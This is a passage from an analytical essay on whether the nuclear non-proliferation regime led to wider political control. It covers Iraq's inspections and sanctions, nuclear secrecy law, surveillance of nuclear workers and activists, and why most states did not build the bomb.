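Inspectors can rarely prove that a country has no banned weapons left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned that "no indication" of banned work in Iraq did not mean that there was none. It could still reach a fairly confident judgement, because little nuclear material was missing and the plants were large. Nerve gas and bacteria are much easier to hide, and UNSCOM never reached a similarly confident judgement about them.

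### Sanctions without an end date

The Security Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990 to force it out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 kept the embargo in place to make Iraq disarm. Food and medicine were exempt, but Iraq could not freely sell oil to pay for them until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

The resolution had no expiry date, so lifting the embargo required a new decision, which any permanent member could veto. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not accept that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The veto allowed one government to prolong sanctions that the Council had approved for a narrower reason. Albright's position also weakened Iraq's motive to cooperate.

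Before the embargo Iraq had imported about 70% of its food. The government rationed what was left. Bombing had also damaged water, sewage and power systems, and Iraq had little money to repair them. In 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil for food and medicine, but long negotiations meant that the first oil did not flow until December 1996. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, resigned in 1998 in protest at the sanctions.

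The best-known figure for the harm, half a million dead children, came from a 1999 survey by Unicef, the UN children's agency, which asked women about the births and deaths of their children. In the part of Iraq that Saddam Hussein controlled, the survey covered about 24,000 households, and his government supplied the interviewers. The results showed that deaths before age five jumped from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and stayed high. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if the child death rate had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

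The jump almost certainly did not happen. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the survey with three others from 2004, 2006 and 2011. None of these showed a large, lasting rise after 1990, and all put the rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 data to get sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the answers.

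Both opponents of the 2003 invasion and Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister at the time, used the false figures. In 2010 Blair cited a fall in child mortality from 130 to 40 per 1,000 as a benefit of removing Saddam. Spagat (2010) challenged both the half-million figure and Blair's use of it.

*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by GICJ, a group that campaigns for Iraqi victims, rejects the 2017 finding. The later surveys do have weaknesses. The organisers of the 2004 survey interviewed every household again because they thought women were leaving out so many deaths. But three separate surveys agree with one another, and none of them matches the 1999 survey.

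Sanctions still did considerable harm. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that they greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, and the later surveys still show a slight rise in child deaths around 1991. The death rate for small children also doesn't measure lost wages and savings, or untreated illness in adults. The whole population lived under sanctions for nearly thirteen years because of a dispute it had no means of settling.

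### Spies among the inspectors

UNSCOM depended on governments for almost everything. They lent it most of its inspectors, and the aircraft, equipment and experts they provided were worth about twice what it spent in cash. An American U-2 spy plane took photographs for it. Foreign intelligence led inspectors to some of their best finds, so UNSCOM would have missed much of Iraq's programme if it had refused such help.

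In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began intercepting the radio traffic of the Iraqi security units that it suspected of moving weapons. These units also guarded Saddam. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the intercepts for its own purposes, which by then included removing him from power. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had also hidden listening equipment in the UN's remote camera system without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM from 1997, denied letting any government use it for spying. But Iraq had complained for years that some inspectors were spies, and the reports showed that the complaint had some basis.

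By then the inspections had collapsed. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had flown to Baghdad to settle a dispute over Saddam's palaces. The Acronym Institute's *Iraq-UN Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) reproduces the resulting agreement, in which Iraq again promised unrestricted access and the UN promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq stopped cooperating that autumn. On 15 December Butler reported that UNSCOM could not do its work. The inspectors left the next day, and within hours the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

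The Council had not voted for the attack, and Russia, China and France criticised it. The American military analyst William Arkin counted roughly a hundred targets, of which about half belonged to Saddam's leadership and security apparatus and only thirteen to weapons programmes. This made it look as though the inspections had helped choose targets for a campaign against the government. Iraq then kept weapons inspectors out for almost four years.

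A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. Its inspectors worked for the UN, not for the governments that had lent them. It still accepted tips from intelligence services, but Blix insisted that it pass no information back. Governments had recognised the abuse and changed the rules, but only after UNSCOM had lost its access to Iraq.

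### Three and a half months of inspections

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration prepared to remove Saddam by force. Britain wanted to go through the UN first. On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Council voted for Resolution 1441, which found Iraq still in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. It also gave Iraq thirty days to make a full declaration. According to USINFO (2002), a US government news service, inspectors could now freeze a site, declare an exclusion zone around it and interview people abroad without any Iraqi official present.

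The resolution threatened "serious consequences" for further violations but said that the Council would meet to consider any violation. The American ambassador told the Council that the resolution contained no hidden trigger for war. Because the text was ambiguous, governments that disagreed about an invasion could all vote for it.

Inspections restarted on 27 November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Council that his teams had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapon programme".

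ElBaradei also addressed the main American claims. The US government had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the agency's experts thought they were for rockets, as Iraq maintained. The documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

Blix was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons, since Iraq still could not account for many of the old ones. But Iraq's cooperation had improved. UNMOVIC had ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and 52 of the missiles had been destroyed since 1 March, according to an IAEA inspection update. Blix told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

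The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution that would have cleared the way for war. France threatened to veto it, and the sponsors could not find the nine votes they needed. They withdrew the draft on 17 March. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

Britain's attorney general argued that a 1990 Security Council resolution, which had authorised force to free Kuwait, still allowed the 2003 invasion. He said the ceasefire had only suspended that authority, and Iraq's breach of its terms revived it. Most of the Council disagreed, and in 2004 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal. The British argument is weak because it let two governments decide for themselves that the authority had revived, while most Council members wanted inspections to continue.

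An American-led search team of more than a thousand people then spent over a year looking for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Troops did find several thousand chemical shells and warheads from before 1991, many of them corroded. The team also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

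### Counting the dead

Researchers have counted the war's victims in two ways. Iraq Body Count, a project based in Britain, lists individual civilian deaths from press reports, hospitals, morgues and official records. It misses deaths that nobody recorded, so its total is a minimum. Other researchers ask a sample of households who has died and scale the results up to the whole country. They can also estimate "excess" deaths, those above the pre-war rate, which include people who died because hospitals or water supplies had failed.

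| Source | Period from March 2003 | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | To December 2011 | Individual reports | About 115,000 civilians killed by violence |
| Burnham and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2006 | To July 2006 | 1,849 households | 655,000 excess deaths (393,000 to 943,000) |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, 2008 | To June 2006 | 9,345 households | 151,000 violent deaths (104,000 to 223,000) |
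| Hagopian and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, 2013 | To mid-2011 | 2,000 households | 405,000 excess deaths (48,000 to 751,000) |

The 2006 figure is probably much too high. It includes about 600,000 violent deaths, four times the estimate from the Family Health Survey, which covered almost the same period and visited five times as many homes. The main American association of pollsters later censured Gilbert Burnham for refusing to disclose basic details of his methods. But the Family Health Survey's interviewers could not safely reach about a tenth of their areas, including some of the most violent, so the researchers estimated deaths there using Iraq Body Count's figures.

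Even by the lower estimates, well over 100,000 people died violently. Insurgents, militias and criminals did most of the killing, and Iraq Body Count attributes about one in eight civilian deaths directly to the American-led forces. But the invaders had removed the government that kept order, and under the law of occupation they were responsible for public safety.

### The invaders as the government

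From May 2003 to June 2004 the United States and Britain governed Iraq through the Coalition Provisional Authority, led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer. In its first regulation, the authority gave itself all the executive, legislative and judicial power it needed to achieve its aims. Bremer banned senior members of the former ruling Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army, which put hundreds of thousands of armed men out of work. The authority also rewrote the laws on foreign investment and taxes. In March 2004 it closed a Shia newspaper, *al-Hawza*, for inciting violence, and an uprising followed.

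This was general political control, and Iraqis had no legal way to end it. The Security Council had not authorised the invasion, but in May 2003 it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with the legal duties of occupiers. Bremer handed power to an Iraqi interim government after fourteen months. American troops stayed until December 2011.

A weapons ban supplied the public reason for invading Iraq, and the invasion then gave the occupiers power over everything else. Nobody had designed the occupation to enforce the ban, and the occupation authority's orders on taxes and newspapers had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

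### How the special powers ended

The Council lifted the trade embargo in May 2003, before anyone had settled what had happened to the weapons. The occupiers did not let UNMOVIC back in. They allowed the IAEA a short visit in June, after looters had broken into the uranium stores at Tuwaitha. UNMOVIC kept a staff in New York who studied satellite pictures of Iraq.

On 29 June 2007 the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate and the agency's special mandate in Iraq. Russia abstained because UN inspectors had never confirmed that Iraq had disarmed. The ban on civilian nuclear work remained until 15 December 2010, when the Council lifted it along with the other weapons restrictions of 1991, leaving Iraq with the same duties as most other states. By then Iraq had joined the treaty against chemical weapons and signed an Additional Protocol, which it was applying provisionally.

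The powers over Iraq ended, but some lasted nearly twenty years, although the nuclear programme had stopped in the first year. The 2015 deal with Iran reduced the risk of powers outlasting their purpose by setting dates on which many restrictions would lapse unless someone acted to keep them.

No other NPT member has had to accept the near-unlimited right to search imposed on Iraq. For everyone else, the regime's response was the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary and much narrower. But the agency first used wipe samples in Iraq, and first made substantial use of governments' intelligence there, and both became normal parts of its work.

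The closest later parallel was the disarmament of Syria's chemical weapons. In September 2013 the Council ordered Syria to give inspectors unfettered access to any site and to people they wanted to interview. Syria's government had agreed to disarm under a deal between the United States and Russia, and Russia made sure that the resolution did not authorise force. Governments had also learned from the argument over Iraq. When the Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006, Russia and China insisted on citing the article of the UN Charter that covers measures short of force, so that nobody could later claim the Council had implicitly authorised war.

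### How far the ban was to blame

Iraq belongs in the record because the Security Council, which enforces the nuclear ban, wrote the ceasefire terms, and the IAEA carried out part of them. But the special inspections rested on that ceasefire rather than on the NPT, and most of the unanswered questions in 2003 concerned chemical and biological weapons.

The non-proliferation regime made the war easier to start. Twelve years of resolutions had marked Iraq as a lawbreaker and left it to prove that it had no weapons. American and British officials treated weapons that the inspectors listed as unaccounted for as weapons that Iraq had. Blair's government also based its legal case on the old resolutions, and might not have joined the war without a legal case. Yet the bodies that ran the regime did not choose war. The inspectors wanted more time, and the Security Council would not authorise an attack.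 The US Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998, four years before Resolution 1441.

The belief that Iraq had banned weapons was probably sincere for the most part, but American leaders wanted Saddam gone anyway and were not willing to let inspectors test it. The invasion went ahead while inspections were weakening the case for it, and Britain's official Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the war before exhausting the peaceful options. Calling the weapons a pretext explains why the invasion went ahead, but it also suggests that the leaders knew the claim was false, and the evidence for that is poor. Many intelligence services, including some in countries that opposed the war, believed that Iraq had kept chemical or biological weapons, and Blix had suspected it too. After his capture Saddam told an American interrogator that he had feared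 looking weak to Iran, which helps to explain why he did not do more to clear up the doubt.

The facts best fit a regime that set a real limit but could not hold its strongest member, the United States, to it. ElBaradei said publicly that the American evidence was wrong, and he kept his job even though Washington tried to block his third term in 2005. Because the Council refused to authorize the war, many allies stayed out and the United States had to bear most of the cost. But neither the inspectors nor the Council could stop the invasion. The division of power that kept the IAEA from ruling any country also left it unable to protect Iraq, which had in fact disarmed.

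## Secrecy and policing inside nuclear states

National governments, unlike the IAEA, can arrest, vet and silence people. In the name of nuclear security, they have tapped telephones, stopped a magazine article and fenced off whole cities. If the nuclear ban led to general political control over people, the evidence should be in what these governments did at home.

Governments have had two reasons for these measures. A state with nuclear weapons wants to hide its designs and factories from rivals. Any state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whether or not it has weapons, must keep the material from thieves. Only the second reason comes from banning the bomb, and it would remain even if no government had one.

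### Secret from birth

In the spring of 1946, the American government's consultants had a plan for an international atomic authority that relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog. But that April, a Senate committee added a severe secrecy clause to a domestic atomic energy bill.

U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which President Truman signed that August, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the nuclear industry and made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country. It also classed all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power as "restricted data" until the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States could face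 life in prison or execution. Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the rigid controls of the wartime bomb project.

Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" in a way that required no such decision, regardless of who had produced the information. According to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, lawyers could therefore read the Act to mean that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret". On that reading, a physicist who thought of a new bomb design at home would immediately hold restricted data, and could break the law by describing it to a colleague.

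Scientists objected to secrecy early. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists who wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile, and soon found themselves testing the limits of what people could discuss. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos.

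The secrecy rule in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is 22 years older than the NPT and was first meant to protect an American monopoly. The Act stopped officials from sharing bomb secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the weapon.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, tested the rule. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had used published sources, interviews and factory visits to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The magazine wanted to publish his article to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate. In late February an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government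 sued.

The government argued that even public information could become secret once someone had selected it and put it together. It did not claim that Morland had stolen anything. Bethe, whose own article the commission had censored in 1950, gave evidence for the government. He said that Morland's text described the essential design of the weapon and that he did not believe outsiders knew it.

On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren forbade publication of the technical passages. In his ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), he conceded that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error,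 whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo. Warren decided for the government because of this "disparity of risk".

A judge who reasons like this will almost always side with the censor, because a small chance of catastrophe outweighs any ordinary loss of liberty. Warren did not estimate how much the article would raise the risk of war. He also saw no reason for the public to need technical details to debate nuclear policy, although the magazine had complained that officials used technical secrecy to avoid debate.

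The secret did not last. According to *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* (Diamond, 1981), officials at Los Alamos had mistakenly put more than a hundred classified documents on the shelves of a public library there. In September 1979 another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, describing much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the ban at six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

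The government dropped the case before a higher court could decide whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the rule is still law. But no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Fissile material was still scarce and the industry needed to build a bomb was still expensive, so the government could still control the weapon after the information was out. Limits on publishing AI research would matter more if the hardware were easy to get.

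### Vetted workers and closed cities

Under the 1946 Act, the FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who wanted access to restricted data. The best-known person to lose his clearance was J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the consultants of 1946. The commission revoked it in 1954, citing his communist friends of the 1930s and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

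These checks protected information. In 1974 Congress allowed the commission to run the same kind of check on people who handled fissile material, even if they knew no secrets. *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975) describes how Kerr-McGee, which made nuclear fuel in Oklahoma, gave its workers lie-detector tests. The company asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had slept with a colleague. It reassigned those who refused the test to menial work. The questions about unions and reporters had little to do with theft, and they gave the company power over its critics.

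The Soviet Union controlled whole populations to keep its nuclear weapons work secret. From the late 1940s it built ten closed cities for this work, partly with prison labour. The cities had code names such as Arzamas-16 and did not appear on public maps. Guards and fences surrounded them, and nobody could enter without a permit. In the early years, many residents could not leave freely. By the end of the Soviet period, more than 700,000 people lived in these cities, with better housing and food than most Soviet citizens had. When a tank of radioactive waste exploded at one of the cities' plants in 1957, the government hid the accident from the public for more than thirty years.

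The Soviet Union's closed nuclear cities were a form of general political control, but nuclear weapons alone do not explain them. The Soviet government also restricted movement in the rest of the country and closed other cities that had no nuclear work. The United States also needed secrecy to build bombs, and it too began with fenced towns. But while the Soviet Union kept its nuclear towns closed, the United States opened the gates of Oak Ridge to the public in 1949 and those of Los Alamos in 1957, and kept guards around the laboratories and plants.

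### Armed police

The British case better shows what guarding nuclear material requires. Since 1955 a special constabulary had protected the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, mostly without guns. In 1976 the energy secretary, Tony Benn, asked Parliament to arm it. According to Hansard, Parliament's official report, Benn said that terrorists might try to steal plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that Britain must not look like a soft target.

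Benn wanted armed guards only at four research and reprocessing sites and on the journeys between them. He argued that ordinary power stations did not need them because their fresh fuel was not dangerous and their spent fuel was too radioactive to steal. Other MPs pressed him on whether constables could go anywhere with a gun on mere suspicion. Benn replied that the government envisaged this only in hot pursuit, just after an attack. The Liberal MP Alan Beith pointed out that a law may grant much wider powers than a minister envisages.

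Later history shows that Beith had a point. The force grew from 400 to 600 officers between 1976 and 1979, according to Diamond. Now called the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, it has more than a thousand officers and also guards power stations. A 2023 law let it work outside the nuclear industry. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) describes how the force carried out three months of armed patrols on cross-Channel ferries and took over policing at four non-nuclear sites, including the gas terminals at St Fergus and Bacton. The force now supplies over 60% of the extra armed police that Britain can call on in an emergency, according to Police Professional's *CNC provides 60 per cent of UK armed-policing surge capability* (2026). It has also helped to protect visiting heads of government.

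The police force that Parliament armed to protect plutonium now does other work too. The expansion took almost fifty years and needed new legislation, and the officers still mostly guard places rather than watch people. It is a real but modest example of powers extending beyond their original purpose.

### The forecast of a plutonium state

In the 1970s many experts expected a much larger problem. Governments planned to reprocess spent fuel on a large scale and use the plutonium in ordinary reactors, and later in breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. Plutonium would become a commercial fuel that travelled by road and rail. Critics called this the plutonium economy.

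Russell Ayres set out the legal consequences in 1975. Unlike spent fuel, separated plutonium needs no heavy shielding, so a thief could carry it away. Plutonium accounting at the time allowed an error of 0.5%, enough for someone to steal small amounts over time without being noticed, so employers would have to investigate their staff. Thieves might also come from outside, and the police would need informers and wiretaps to identify them. Judges were unlikely to refuse the warrants. They had approved all 816 applications for wiretaps in 1971 and all but five of 860 in 1972.

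If someone stole plutonium, the police would have to search from house to house, because well-wrapped plutonium gives off too little radiation to detect from the street. Ayres expected courts to allow searches of whole neighbourhoods, and perhaps martial law, because a city could be destroyed if they refused. He thought the case for such searches would be overwhelming once plutonium was in circulation, so the public had to consider the loss of liberty before deciding to use it as fuel.

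A British Royal Commission on the environmental effects of nuclear power, led by the physicist Brian Flowers, a supporter of nuclear power, gave a similar warning. In *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, Flowers (1976) wrote that an effective security service would have to act before any theft, by infiltrating dangerous groups and monitoring nuclear workers and members of the public. It would also need powers to search and clear whole areas. The commission reported fears of "gradual but inexorable infringements of personal freedom". These fears were about the next fifty years, not the 1970s, and the commission did not want Britain to abandon nuclear power, as the environment secretary noted in Hansard (1977).

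The Austrian writer Robert Jungk went furthest in his 1977 book *Der Atomstaat* ("The Atomic State"), published in English as *The New Tyranny*. He argued that an industry that could not risk having a single traitor or saboteur would come to treat its workers and opponents as enemies. Even if industrial countries became like concentration camps, he wrote, they could never be sure of preventing nuclear blackmail.

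British ministers said they would watch opponents of nuclear power only if their activities were "subversive, violent or otherwise unlawful". In December 1977 a Welsh MP told the Commons that subversion was not a crime in English law, so the word could cover any view the government disliked (Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, 1977). Another member answered that the trade unions would protect the workers. The unions might have protected the workers, but not their families and friends, whom the Welsh MP expected the security service to investigate next.

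American police were already watching lawful opponents of the nuclear industry. Diamond reports that Los Angeles officers infiltrated anti-nuclear groups from 1977, and that one came to chair a group's committee. The Georgia Power Company had nine investigators and an intelligence budget of $750,000 a year. Most of these activists were protesting against ordinary power stations, not plutonium plants, so watching them protected the companies' interests far more than the ban.

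### The bugging of Klaus Traube

The clearest case was that of Klaus Traube, a senior manager at Interatom, the company that was building a breeder reactor at Kalkar in West Germany. Traube had met Hans-Joachim Klein through a lawyer he knew, and in December 1975 Klein took part in an armed attack on a meeting of oil ministers in Vienna. The domestic intelligence service had already been watching Traube and feared he might help terrorists get plutonium or sabotage a reactor.

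The service tapped Traube's telephone and opened his post, but found nothing of substance. Around New Year 1976 its agents broke into his house, searched it and hid a microphone, according to *Zeitschrift Neue Justiz (NJ) DDR 1977, Seite 336* (1977). This law journal was published in East Germany, which had a motive to embarrass the West German government, but its account of these events is accurate. The microphone produced no evidence either. By then officials had warned Traube's employer, and he lost his job.

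The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in late February 1977. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, at first defended it. No law clearly allowed the service to break into a home, so he relied on the general legal defence of necessity, which can excuse an illegal act that prevents a greater harm. Judge Warren used much the same reasoning two years later. Maihofer soon had to admit that the suspicion against Traube was unfounded, and he resigned in 1978 after further trouble over the security services. Traube became one of the country's best-known critics of nuclear power.

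The state also looked for whoever had leaked the files. In December 1977 members of the West German parliament asked whether anyone had paid for the files, and whether prosecutors were investigating an intelligence officer for taking bribes (Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 8/1344*, 1977).

Officials broke the law to keep dangerous material and equipment out of the wrong hands, not to protect a bomb design, since West Germany had no nuclear weapons and had promised never to build any. The case therefore counts against the ban in a way that Oppenheimer's does not. Much as Ayres had forecast, an innocent person came under suspicion because of a job and an acquaintance, and officials set the rules aside because they feared a catastrophe. But West Germany was also facing a campaign of left-wing terrorism, and its police were intruding on people with no link to nuclear energy as well. A free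 press exposed the abuse within fourteen months, which the atomic state Jungk described would not have allowed.

### Why the forecast went untested

Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but the authorities never let it operate, and the site is now an amusement park. Most other breeder programmes also achieved little. President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely in 1977, partly because of India's test of 1974. Congress stopped paying for the American breeder at Clinch River in 1983, and France closed its large Superphénix reactor in the late 1990s. Russia still runs two breeders, and China and India have built their own, but breeders did not become the normal source of electricity anywhere.

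The reasons had little to do with civil liberties. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* (Barton, 1981) lists high interest rates, long regulatory delays and slower growth in energy demand. Low uranium prices, which had kept reprocessing plants few, also hurt breeder reactors. John Barton, a law professor at Stanford, had warned the US regulator in 1975 that a nuclear threat could bring troops and house-to-house searches. By 1981 he thought terrorism in general was the greater danger to civil liberties, because civilian plutonium was not going to be common.

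The Flowers commission expected Britain to have several hundred shipments of plutonium a year by 2000 and several thousand by 2030. It looked fifty years ahead, to 2026, and by then Britain had no plutonium economy. Britain did separate about 140 tonnes of plutonium, easily enough for thousands of bombs, but nearly all of it is stored at Sellafield (formerly Windscale). A large stock in one guarded place needs a few hundred trustworthy people, but many thousands would be needed if it were spread across dozens of plants with lorries running between them.

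France provides a partial test of these forecasts. It has recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors since the 1980s, and up to ten tonnes a year travel by road under armed escort from the reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy to a fuel factory in the south. In 2003, after Greenpeace stopped one of the lorries, the government made information about such transports a defence secret. But France has not imposed martial law or searched a city for stolen plutonium. The most alarming forecasts therefore look too pessimistic about moderate use of plutonium, at least in a country that has not suffered a major theft. France has only one main route between two main plants, though, so its experience is weak evidence about a world with hundreds of them.

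Ayres's basic claim was that if bomb material became common, governments would have to watch many more people. Nobody has refuted this, because bomb material stayed rare. Barnett's argument about AI has the same structure, with cheap computing in place of plutonium. The nuclear record cannot show that governments would be as restrained if what they had to control became common, and the way Traube was treated is a reason to doubt it.

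### The bomb and the presidency

The American historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb did more political damage at the top of government than among workers or protesters. He traces much of the modern presidency to the wartime bomb project, which spent about two billion dollars while hardly anyone in Congress knew what it was for. In his account, the project became the model for later secret programmes. The president also gained sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Because a decision might have to come within minutes, the country had to be permanently ready to obey one person, and Congress and the courts became used to deferring to the president in other matters too.

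Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, makes a constitutional argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A large conventional war also needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who can desert, refuse or complain, so the population has a second chance to withhold consent. A nuclear attack needs only a president and a few officers. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic government, however well a particular president behaves.

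Presidential power also has other causes. Presidents sent troops abroad without a declaration of war long before 1945, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam, which Congress never declared either, needed hundreds of thousands of conscripts. The New Deal, a large standing army and the rest of the Cold War also strengthened the office. Wills is therefore less convincing about the general growth of the presidency than about nuclear secrecy. Still, no law requires a president to ask Congress before using nuclear weapons, and nobody else in the American system can lawfully cause so much destruction with a single order.

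A leader's power to start a nuclear war comes from having the bomb, not from the NPT. The treaty keeps most leaders from having this power because it bars their countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scarry wants to eliminate the weapons, which would mean a stricter ban with no exempt states.

Other effects have mixed causes. The US government suppressed Morland's article both to protect American weapon designs and to stop other countries from copying them, and Warren relied mainly on the second reason. Guards in a nuclear-weapon state protect the same kinds of metal whether it is meant for warheads or for fuel. Benn told Parliament that he was only giving civilian plutonium the armed protection that military plutonium already had. International rules now also require some of this policing. A 1979 convention negotiated through the IAEA requires its members to make nuclear theft a crime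 and to protect nuclear material on international journeys. An amendment in force since 2016 extends the duty of protection to material used, stored or moved within a country. Each government still chooses its own guards and decides how closely to investigate them.

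## Other reasons the nuclear ban stayed limited

Scarce bomb material, the IAEA's narrow mandate and enforcement by governments helped keep the nuclear ban limited, but they may not have been the main reasons. Most governments did not want the bomb. The United States privately talked some allies out of pursuing it. The treaty exempted the five states that would have been hardest to force, and when the ban failed, other countries could tolerate the result. If these conditions were the main reasons, the regime's design deserves less credit, and a ban without such conditions might have to be much harsher.

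### Most governments did not want the bomb

Asked in March 1963 whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Today there are nine: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

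Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and expected these numbers only if the talks failed. He got a partial ban that August, but it allowed underground tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea later tested their first bombs underground, so the ban can't explain much of the gap.

In the online magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, traces the forecast to a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a month earlier. The study named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had built one by then. India and South Africa did so later, and South Africa then dismantled its weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, all rich industrial countries, never built any. Pakistan and North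 Korea, which were much poorer, built nuclear weapons even though they were not on the list.

Most of the countries best able to make a bomb didn't, so the difficulty of making one can't explain this pattern. Robichaud concludes that there are only nine nuclear powers because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building a bomb. Few people expected this. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was able to.

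Swedish scientists began studying the bomb in 1945, and the country had its own uranium and was planning reactors that could have supplied plutonium. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, the armed forces worried that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships, and many officials assumed that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked. For these reasons, and not because of inspectors or sanctions, the government kept putting off a decision and had largely given up the idea by the time it signed the NPT in 1968.

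Demand depended partly on the regime, though. A government has less reason to build a bomb if it trusts its neighbours not to, and safeguards help to establish that trust. Robichaud thinks a general expectation that respectable countries do without nuclear weapons may have mattered more than controls or threats, and the treaty helped to create that expectation. Nobody knows how many of the countries that abstained would have changed their minds without the treaty.

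The treaty also let undecided governments lawfully keep the option of building nuclear weapons later. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes "hedging", in which a country develops nuclear skills and facilities for civilian use and puts off any decision about weapons. A stricter ban would have forced more of these countries to choose between obeying and cheating.

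Allison and Herzog also repeat earlier scholars' point that a country needs both the will and the opportunity to build a bomb. They worry that AI and 3D printing will make building one easier, leading governments once put off by the difficulty to reconsider. If so, demand in the past may have been weak partly because the work was so hard.

Weak demand for nuclear weapons helps explain why the regime punished so few governments, but not why inspectors could leave ordinary people alone even in Iraq and Iran, where the government was working hard on enrichment. The need for large plants explains that better.

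### Private pressure on allies

Some governments did want a bomb but gave it up after the United States pressured them. They depended on American protection, so Washington could threaten them privately and had little need for sanctions.

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but some of its leaders wanted a share in another country's. In 1963 the Americans offered their allies a jointly run NATO nuclear force. Kennedy said at a press conference that the offer was meant to meet a need the Europeans had raised and was not essential to American security. The force was never created, but NATO gave West Germany a role in its nuclear planning, and American bombs stayed on West German soil for German aircraft to carry in wartime. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969, although Franz Josef Strauss, its finance minister, had compared the draft to the Treaty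 of Versailles.

South Korea's ruler, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

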